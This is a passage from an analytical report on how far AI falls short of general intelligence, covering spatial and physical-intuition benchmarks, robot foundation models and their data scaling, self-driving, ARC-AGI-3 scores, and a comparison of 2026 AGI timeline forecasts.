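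*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that by August 2025, GPT-5 was better than people at estimating the sizes of objects and rooms. People are poor at judging measurements by eye, which makes them easier to beat at this task. GPT-5 was still worse than people at imagining a scene from another viewpoint and at questions that combine several spatial skills.

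Harder tests showed larger gaps. On MMSI-Bench, people averaged 97.2, while a 4-billion-parameter model designed for spatial reasoning scored 26.1, according to *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025). *MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025), a related video test, found that models trained specifically on spatial tasks did not do well on its new questions either. The gains from such training may therefore reflect practice with particular kinds of question more than a general sense of space. Both results are from late 2025, before the jump between OpenAI's two 2026 models.

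### Intuitive physics

Psychologists test what babies understand about objects by showing them possible events and impossible ones, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that researchers adapted this test to video models by measuring how far each frame departs from the model's prediction. A model passes if this difference, called "surprise", is larger for the impossible video than for the possible one.

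The first version of V-JEPA did as well as people or better on IntPhys, an early test of this kind, according to *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). This was a notable success for predicting codes, since nobody had programmed the system with facts about objects. But the human baseline was low, as people misjudged between 10% and 40% of the pairs, depending on the condition. The result also depended on how the researchers summarised V-JEPA's surprise over a video. When it judged single videos, the highest value worked well and the average did not.

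The success did not carry over to more realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (2025) tests whether a model expects objects to keep existing when hidden, keep their properties, move along unbroken paths and not pass through one another. Its videos add moving shadows, natural obstructions and moving cameras. Most models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, while people, who learn these things in early childhood, were almost always right. The results predate the models of 2026.

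A model can also answer questions about physics by using shortcuts, such as learning that a certain kind of scene usually goes with a certain answer. The MVP test counters this with pairs of nearly identical videos that have the same question but opposite answers. A model scores only if it gets both right. Guessing at random would get a quarter of the pairs right, and always giving the same answer would get none. The system that combined V-JEPA 2 with a language model got 44.5% right, which is clearly better than chance but far from dependable.

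### Seeing or reasoning

An AI that miscounts rings may have failed to see them separately, or it may have seen them and lost track. Su and colleagues state that their checks reduce other causes of error but do not isolate perception. The misreading of "cirto" is also hard to attribute, because the model may detect the letters and then replace them with a more likely word. Physics tests have a similar problem. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) points out that a good score may reflect a general ability to follow changes over time, without any specific understanding of how objects behave.

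Some results suggest that reasoning is not the main obstacle. Prompting models to write out their reasoning often helps on mathematics, but it produced no meaningful gain on *MMSI-Video-Bench*. Extra information about the three-dimensional layout did not help either, so a lack of depth information is also unlikely to explain the models' difficulty.

A more direct check would be to ask a model the same question twice, once with a picture and once with an exact written description of the scene. If the model could tell which way a fox was looking from the description but not from the picture, its vision would be at fault. If it failed both times, better cameras or encoders would not help. Counting would need more care, since a written list of 106 rings is also easy to miscount.

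## How well machines act in the physical world

If perception is a separate obstacle to AGI, machines should fall furthest short in tasks that require sensing and acting at the same time. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this case in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). He considers picking up a coffee mug much more complex than predicting the next word, because it involves the shape of the scene, the movement of the hand and the contact with the cup. Robots have still improved quickly since 2025, largely through methods borrowed from language models.

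### From camera image to motor command

Many of the most capable robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and put out movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one built by the company Physical Intelligence for a wheeled robot with two arms. It repeats these steps:

1. Cameras on the robot's wrists and body photograph the scene. Software turns the pictures and the positions of the joints into tokens.
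2. The model reads these tokens along with an instruction, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and writes the next small step in words, such as "pick up the cup".
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random numbers in place of movements and removes the noise in ten rounds, guided by the pictures and the written step. This produces a short series of target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the wheels.
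4. Simple controllers drive the motors towards these targets, 50 times a second.

Starting from noise lets the action expert produce one of several good movements instead of their average. If one person reached around a vase to the left and another to the right, the average of the two movements would hit the vase.

The successor, π0.7, has about 5 billion parameters. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain that it plans 50 movements at a time and carries out 15 or 25 of them before planning again, which on most of their robots means two or three plans a second. It can take in pictures from four cameras and three pictures of the intended result. At 256 tokens a picture, the figure used earlier, the 4-billion-parameter main network needs

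7 × 256 × 2 × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per plan.

Planning three times a second takes about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a small fraction of the top speed of one H100 chip. Unless robots need far larger models, the compute available to run those models does not limit what robots can do.

### Where the practice comes from

Training usually includes demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while software records the images and movements. The model learns to predict the movements from the images. These recordings are exactly the data needed for training, but each robot produces at most one hour of them per hour of operation. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, adds that they tend to cover a narrow range of tasks and places. The company therefore collected data without a robot by having people do everyday tasks with handheld grippers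 that record their movements.

Video of people using their hands is easier to get, but it contains no motor commands, and human hands differ from robot grippers. In *UniWAM* (2026), adding first-person human video to robot recordings helped only once the training data reached about 1,000 hours.

Robots can also learn from their own attempts, including the bad ones. Ai and colleagues label each attempt with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, they ask for high speed, a quality of 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, the model kept improving as they added worse and worse demonstrations with these labels, while the extra data could make it worse without them.

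Simulation is the cheapest source of training data, since a computer can run thousands of practice sessions at once, but its physics is approximate. Developers therefore vary the friction, weights and lighting at random, so that the robot learns to handle a range of conditions that should include the real ones. OpenAI trained a robot hand this way in 2019 to solve a Rubik's cube. After about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. The newer systems from Physical Intelligence and Xiaomi learn mainly from recordings of real objects.

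### Success in unfamiliar places

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. It put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, usually in two to five minutes. They scored it by the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink counts as about 50%.

Variety in the training data mattered more than its amount. Performance generally improved as the researchers raised the number of locations in the household data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of training samples the same. With 104 locations, the model did about as well in mock homes as one trained on data from those same homes. Leaving out pictures and text from the web made no clear difference to how well the robot did chores, but it made the robot worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object. Web data therefore seems to help a robot recognize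 things, while it learns how to move from data collected by robots.

New tasks are harder for robots than new homes. When researchers told π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did part of the job after a few false starts, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, and after training on those spoken instructions it could work without the person. The company had not collected demonstrations of the task, but after a long search it found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in the training data. It is hard to be sure that any task is new to a model trained on such a large dataset.

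The highest success rates come from Generalist's *GEN-1*, a company announcement from April 2026. Generalist trained the model on half a million hours of data from devices that people wore as they worked. With about one hour of robot data for each task, the model averaged 99% on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 19% without the earlier training. Generalist admits that not every task it tried reached this level, so the 99% average does not apply to robot work in general.

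In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini Robotics had an average success rate of 79% on six long tasks, such as packing a lunch box, after extra training on thousands of demonstrations of each task.

Two other papers tested Physical Intelligence's older models and got lower results. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested π0 on four real tasks, including unzipping a bag and folding shorts. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 on simulated tasks.

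| Test | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1, selected tasks | 99% | Developer |
| π0.7, tasks seen in training | Often over 90% | Developer |
| π0.7, new tasks or new pairings of task and robot | 60 to 80% | Developer |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, four known tasks in new places | 75% | Developer |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, RoboDojo simulation test | 14% | Developer |
| π0, four tasks with familiar objects | 72% | *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* |
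| π0, the same tasks with new objects | About 58% | *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* |
| π0.5, new simulated tasks | 24% | *Embodied Interpretability* |

The tests differ too much for a ranking, but success falls as tasks become less familiar. Xiaomi's 14% was the best result among the ten models it compared on RoboDojo.

Robots can also fail at familiar tasks that require precision. In the simulated tests, π0.5 took meat off a grill every time but never fitted a square peg, placed the cups or put a shape into a sorter, although it had trained on all of these tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that a robot's ability to cope with new places and objects is largely independent of its precise physical skill, which depends on the manipulation data. If so, adding recordings from a thousand more kitchens may not improve a robot's ability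 to fit a peg.

### What more data buys

Robot learning now has scaling laws of its own. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person human video and found that the error in predicting hand movements closely followed a formula of the form

error = a − b × ln(hours).

Each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount, and success on a real robot rose as the data grew. The formula must fail eventually, since the error can't fall below zero. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, instead fits a power law, in which each doubling lowers the error by the same percentage.

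Success rates are more useful than prediction errors for judging how far robots have to go. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports them for unfamiliar tasks:

| Hours of training data | Success rate on one robot |
|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% |

Success rose by an average of 13.5 points for each tenfold increase in data. If that continued, reaching 90% would take

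30,000 × 10^(45.9 ÷ 13.5) ≈ 75 million hours.

The last step was steeper, at about 21.6 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate 4 million hours would be enough. Both figures are rough because the comparison did not hold computation constant and the remaining tasks are probably the hardest.

### Data, hardware, method or money

No published dataset comes close to 4 million hours. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used recordings from nine kinds of real robot. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) used only open robot datasets and human video. It suggests that the data barrier may be lower than people assume.

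| Training data | Hours |
|---|---|
| π0.5, mobile robots in homes | 400 |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, real robots | 20,000 |
| *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, open robot data and human video | 38,100 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, handheld grippers | Over 100,000 |
| GEN-1, wearable devices | Over 500,000 |

Now suppose a company ran 10,000 robots for 8 hours a day on 300 days a year:

10,000 × 8 × 300 = 24 million hours a year.

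The fleet would collect 24 million hours of data a year, 48 times GEN-1's total and 1,200 times the 20,000 hours from real robots. It would reach 4 million hours in two months and 75 million in a little over three years. If each robot cost $50,000 and each operator $20 an hour, the first year would cost about $1 billion, roughly what LeCun's company AMI Labs has raised. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly 700 times as much in 2026. Enough money is available, but investors would have to believe the trend will continue.

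Companies disagree about whether robotics is still limited by data. Generalist said in 2025 that it was "no longer limited by data", when the company was adding 10,000 hours of data a week. It found that models with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data while larger ones kept improving, which it took as a sign that physical skill needs more computation than people expect. Xiaomi reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its tests, increasing model size from 2 to 10 billion parameters raised success from 61% to 79%, while increasing movement data from none to 20,000 hours raised it from 26% to 75%. But more than half of the gain from data came from the first 2,500 hours, and the last 10,000 added only six points.

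Robot data is scarce compared with text but plentiful compared with a child's experience. At eight hours a day, a person would need about 170 years to go through GEN-1's recordings, a thousandth of the time needed to read a large language model's training text. Yet the recordings last over 30 times as long as the 16,000 hours a child spends awake in its first four years. Evolution may have given the child a head start, but the comparison supports the view that the learning method is at fault.

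A model can also fit its data without learning what the developers intended, which is another sign of a problem with method. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model that was given the scene but not the instruction. The model predicted the recorded movements nearly as well as one given both, because what people do in a given scene is often obvious. In a simulator that looked different, its success rate was close to zero. More recordings of the same kind would not fix this, though more varied ones might.

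An experiment by Ai and colleagues helps to separate the limits of a robot's software from those of its hardware. Ten expert operators folded shirts by remote control with a pair of heavy industrial arms that none of them had used for this task before. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7, which had never trained on folding laundry with those arms, succeeded 80% of the time. The operators failed about one time in five despite having human perception and judgement, so much of the difficulty must lie in the arms, the grippers or the remote control. But the operators would probably have improved with practice, and the comparison covers only one task.

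### Self-driving as the longest test

Engineers have worked on sensing and acting in cars for longer than in household robots. In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle called Navlab 5 steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. Twenty-five years later, in 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

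Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and Baidu does so in China. These services operate in areas the companies have mapped in detail, and the cars use laser scanners and radar as well as cameras. They also rely on remote staff, who respond when a car requests help with an unclear situation. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars could treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from staff, and that a surge in these requests created a backlog.

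LeCun's complaint that no car can drive itself everywhere without human help therefore still holds, despite the enormous amount of recorded driving. But the cars may still perceive well. A company may keep people on call because a rare mistake can kill someone, and American drivers set a high standard, with only a little over one death per 100 million miles. A household robot might not need to be as reliable, since one that drops one plate in a hundred might be good enough to sell. But it has to handle soft, slippery and fragile things all day, while a car only has to touch the road.

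### Learning by acting without a body

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a system can learn by interacting with something new. It consists of simple turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does and how to win. People can solve all the games. A system scores higher if it needs fewer actions relative to people.

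When the test came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. ARC Prize later reported scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% the same day with a different testing set-up.

The set-up is the software that shows the model each new screen and passes on its moves. ARC Prize uses its standard version to compare models from different companies. The version that gave 99.9% used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's input. A long game produces more screens than are useful to keep, but if the result of an action is dropped from the input, the model has to try the action again to learn what it does. The 37-point difference therefore probably comes more from memory than from perception or reasoning.

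These scores are evidence against the claim that a system needs a body to learn by acting. They are weaker evidence about robots, because a turn-based game pauses until the player moves, offers only a few actions and has no friction. Robots have also needed better memory, and in March 2026 Physical Intelligence added a memory system to its models for tasks longer than ten minutes.

### The missing household robot

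Robots can now clear a dinner table in a stranger's kitchen, which is part of LeCun's test. But he means a machine that can do it when first asked, as a ten-year-old can, and π0.7 needed coaching to use an air fryer. The evidence partly supports his view that a machine must predict the results of its actions. Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 an image generator that draws how the scene should look a few seconds later. The pictures were critical when the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what it had seen in training. But the generator produces whole pictures, which LeCun considers the wrong way to predict.

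Brooks raised a more specific objection in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argued that companies cannot teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos, because human skill depends on touch and a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Ai and colleagues list only camera images and joint positions as π0.7's sensory inputs, yet it folds shirts and makes espresso, so touch is less essential than Brooks's argument suggests. Brooks would expect the failures with pegs and shape sorters, but a lack of precise training data could also explain them. A fair test would be to add touch sensors to the same robot, train it on the same number of demonstrations, and check whether it can then fit the peg.

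Brooks's 1991 design has held up in some respects. Like his early robots, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 has no separate route planner or collision detector, and it corrects itself by looking again. But Brooks expected to add language to a machine that could already move. Physical Intelligence started with a model that could handle language and pictures, and adding movement has been the hard part.

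## How far away forecasters place general intelligence

Forecasts published in 2026 put AGI anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. Forecasters disagree about the evidence, but they also define AGI differently, and some give dates that depend on a stated condition.

### The newest forecasts

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert forecast was that this would happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

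Without the condition, someone with exactly these views would give AGI a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. The institute's definition caps the cost and leaves out physical work, so expensive computation could delay AGI in this sense, but clumsy robots could not.

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, but the results appeared only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies.

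When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the forecast was 2098. That is 56 years later than the forecast for tasks, although occupations consist of tasks and the two dates should be close. AI Impacts does not know why they differ. People may think of physical work such as nursing when they read "occupation" and of office work when they read "task", but nobody has tested this. Until someone does, a gap of a few years between two differently worded forecasts is weak evidence that the forecasters disagree about AI.

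Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as AI that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, but 52% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. Because these shares total 117%, at least 17% of the researchers must hold both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most five years away, so the need for a breakthrough does not by itself imply a distant date.

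The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, makes some of the earliest forecasts. Its August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), relies mainly on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put uplift at 2. He expected the part above 1 to double every five months and thought AI could replace the programmers at an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

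log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028. The starting value is uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the result by only a year.

The forecast time to general intelligence shortened on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expect a system in 2027 that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, and see a 35 to 65% chance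 that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. They also depend heavily on a single estimate about one company, for which METR considered any value from 1.3 to 3 unsurprising. The project's main model predicts ability from effective compute and assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. Perception plays little part in the model because white-collar work doesn't require robots.

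Laboratory leaders mostly expect AGI within a few years. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis said it was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. He proposes testing for AGI by training a system only on knowledge from before 1912 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The obstacles he lists are continual learning, memory and unreliable reasoning, so he places the difficulty more in methods than in computing power or perception. His colleague Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to a Russian news report from late November.

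Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. His company, Anthropic, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for committing to a prediction but considers it unlikely to come true. Amodei and Anthropic have a commercial interest in short forecasts.

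LeCun objects to the method behind such forecasts. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told an audience in July 2026 that language models will not lead to real intelligence. If he is right, extrapolating the progress of language models cannot give a date for AGI, because AGI would have to come from a different technology.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system". An early wording of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a single system to do four things:

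- pass a Turing test of the kind used in the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs
- score 90% on a test of working out what the pronouns in sentences refer to
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the normal controls.

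The system must therefore be able to see a page and a screen, but it needs no body.

The stronger question does require robotic skill, because the system must assemble a model car by following instructions. It must also show competence across many fields and pass a two-hour Turing test. A copy of the question on a prediction market, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, specifies that the test is adversarial and that participants can send pictures and sound as well as text.

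| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – |
| Late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |

The October figures come from Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the March figure from a copy saved by Longterm Wiki, and the July figures from Metaculus's list of questions.

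The robot requirement could explain all, some or none of the gap of about four years. A system qualifies only once it has met every criterion. If forecasters expect AI to pass the long Turing test in 2030 and build the car in 2032, the robot requirement adds two years. If they expect AI to build the car first, removing that requirement would not change the date. Metaculus could measure the effect by asking the stronger question again without the car requirement.

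Forecasters pushed their date for weakly general AI back by ten months while AI models were improving quickly, possibly because someone has to demonstrate a qualifying system, or its developer has to state credibly that it could qualify. A company has little to gain from proving that its best model meets requirements such as playing an old Atari game.

Comparing all the forecasts shows how little the inclusion of physical work explains.

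| Forecast | Made in | Does physical work count? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, all white-collar work | November 2026 | No | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, full range of human cognition | October 2026 | Unclear | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | No | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | July 2026 | Yes, one task | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task | December 2024 | Yes | 2042 |
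| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | December 2024 | Yes | 2098 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a date 18 years later than the Metaculus forecasters, even though the institute's definition excludes physical work and the Metaculus definition includes some. But the institute sets a much higher standard for cognitive work, because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast date seems to depend more on who answers and how high the standard is than on whether physical work is included.

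### What task length measures

METR's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which METR tested in March 2026. Several estimates from 2026 put the recent doubling time at about four months. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, 125 times as long as 16 hours, so at that rate models would need

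log₂ 125 × 4 months ≈ 28 months

to reach it, which gives July 2028. At the 80% success rate, where the same model managed 3 hours and 6 minutes, the calculation gives the middle of 2029.

It is unclear what these dates mean. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds that nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. For this reason, the AI Futures Project now gives more weight to coding uplift.

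The horizon also depends on the kind of task. For software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a horizon about 20 times as long as METR's figure, with well over 100 times plausible. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon is a third to half as long as METR's figure. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks could therefore handle easily checked tasks of about 320 hours, but ordinary company tasks of only five to eight hours.

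In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that real research tasks are messier than METR's chart suggests, and that the tasks models can manage are much shorter. Between June and October, the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations of that chart predicted. Naam says this gap between real work and forecasts grows every month. Redwood Research sees no rapid growth in the gap it measured, but that gap is between two kinds of task.

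METR's results are good evidence that software work needs no body, but they offer little evidence about perception. They also cover a field where computers can check many of the answers, and developers can train models on those checks.

### Ten events that must all happen

The lowest well-developed estimate comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Sanders worked at OpenAI. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less, and that is already in use on a large scale. They divided the arrival of AGI into ten events and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones happen.

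| Event by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
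| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

If someone counts only cognitive work and drops the requirement for robots, the estimate rises to just 0.7%. Dropping the price limit instead raises it to 2.5%, so in this argument computing cost is a much bigger bottleneck than physical skill.

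Multiplying the probabilities of events that are not independent is correct only if each probability already takes the earlier events into account. If two events each have a 50% chance and always occur together, the chance of both is 50%, not 25%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and say their probabilities do take earlier events into account. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today.

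Some of their figures still look too low for conditional probabilities. They write that producing enough chips would be easy if AGI needed little computation and nearly impossible if it needed a great deal. Their estimate for chip production already assumes that AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run. That would be much more likely if it needed little computation, so the chance of producing enough chips should probably be well above 46%. Similarly, the 60% estimate for robots assumes that cheap AGI able to learn faster than people already exists, and such a system could help design them. The chance of avoiding a war also depends on when AGI arrives, since a war in 2040 could not prevent AGI that was in wide use by 2035.

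Correcting for this alone does not produce a high forecast. Raising the probability for chip production to 80% and for robots to 90% brings the total to only 1%. For the total to reach 50%, the ten probabilities would have to average about 93%.

The 16% for running costs matters most, and it rests on a very high estimate of the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith considered probably enough. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, one human equivalent would need 100,000 H100 chips, and each could cost no more than a fortieth of a cent an hour to stay within $25 an hour. At 10¹⁵, the $25 could all go to a single chip. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for this uncertainty by giving an 80% chance that AGI will require computing power within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction.

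Since 2023, models have begun to do hours of expert programming, and a model with 100 billion parameters, like the earlier example, runs on about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Valuable cognitive work can apparently take far less computation than they estimate a brain uses, although the rest of what people do might take more. With a probability of 70% for running costs and 80% for chip production, the total becomes 3%.

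The paper's doubts about learning have held up better. Models still do not pick up a new job as a person does, and Hassabis still counts continual learning among the unsolved problems. The evidence on robots since 2023 is mixed. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the world would have about 75 million humanoid robots in 2031 if current production trends continued. That would be enough robots, but robots are not yet skilled enough, since they cannot reliably fit a peg into a hole.

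### Forecasts that results have overtaken

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares his own and other people's forecasts with what happened. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion by July.

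The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 were even further off, if recent results hold up. Their median date for AI solving an important open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the seven in September 2026, though mathematicians have not finished checking it. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. It passed independent technical tests a week later, but the institute that awards the prizes has not yet accepted it.

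Predictions about task length were also soon out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the Mythos preview came close to that in May. The experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, while the superforecasters expected this in 2028. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026.

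Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he predicted something between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a low score doubles at a steady rate, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

Some predictions instead overestimated the pace of progress. Todd finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18. Events have moved at about 70 to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, according to its publishers. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output so far.

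Forecasters have underestimated AI most badly in mathematics and programming, where answers are relatively easy to check. These errors are a good reason to distrust late dates for that kind of work, but they give little reason to expect AI to do physical work such as plumbing any sooner. No forecast of AGI itself has been resolved in a way that everyone accepts, which Sarma and colleagues count among the field's main weaknesses.

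### What should change a forecaster's mind

The most informative evidence on computing power would come from a training run at least ten times as large as Grok 4's. Earlier dates would become more plausible if the run made a model much better at learning unfamiliar work, while a small gain would give more weight to the possibility that a necessary method is still missing.

If a system matched professionals but cost too much to replace them, a forecaster could estimate a date from how fast its running cost was falling.

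METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic also needs repeating at other companies. Automated researchers can propose experiments faster than chips can run them. Computing power would still limit progress if the acceleration faded while experiments waited for chips, but software would matter more if the acceleration continued without faster growth in the chip supply. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make people reconsider distant forecasts: AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

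METR or another group could measure time horizons for office work that depends on sight, such as checking architectural drawings, and compare them with those for programming. If the visual tasks had a horizon one-eighth as long but the same doubling time of four months, perception would lag by three doublings, or one year. A gap that kept widening would be a reason to expect a much longer delay.

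Forecasters of AGI that includes physical work should watch how robots handle new tasks without coaching. A robot that assembled an unfamiliar model car at the first attempt would be a strong reason to expect such AGI earlier. If robots trained on ten times as much data still failed at precise work, forecasters should give more weight to tests with added touch sensors than to further growth in data.
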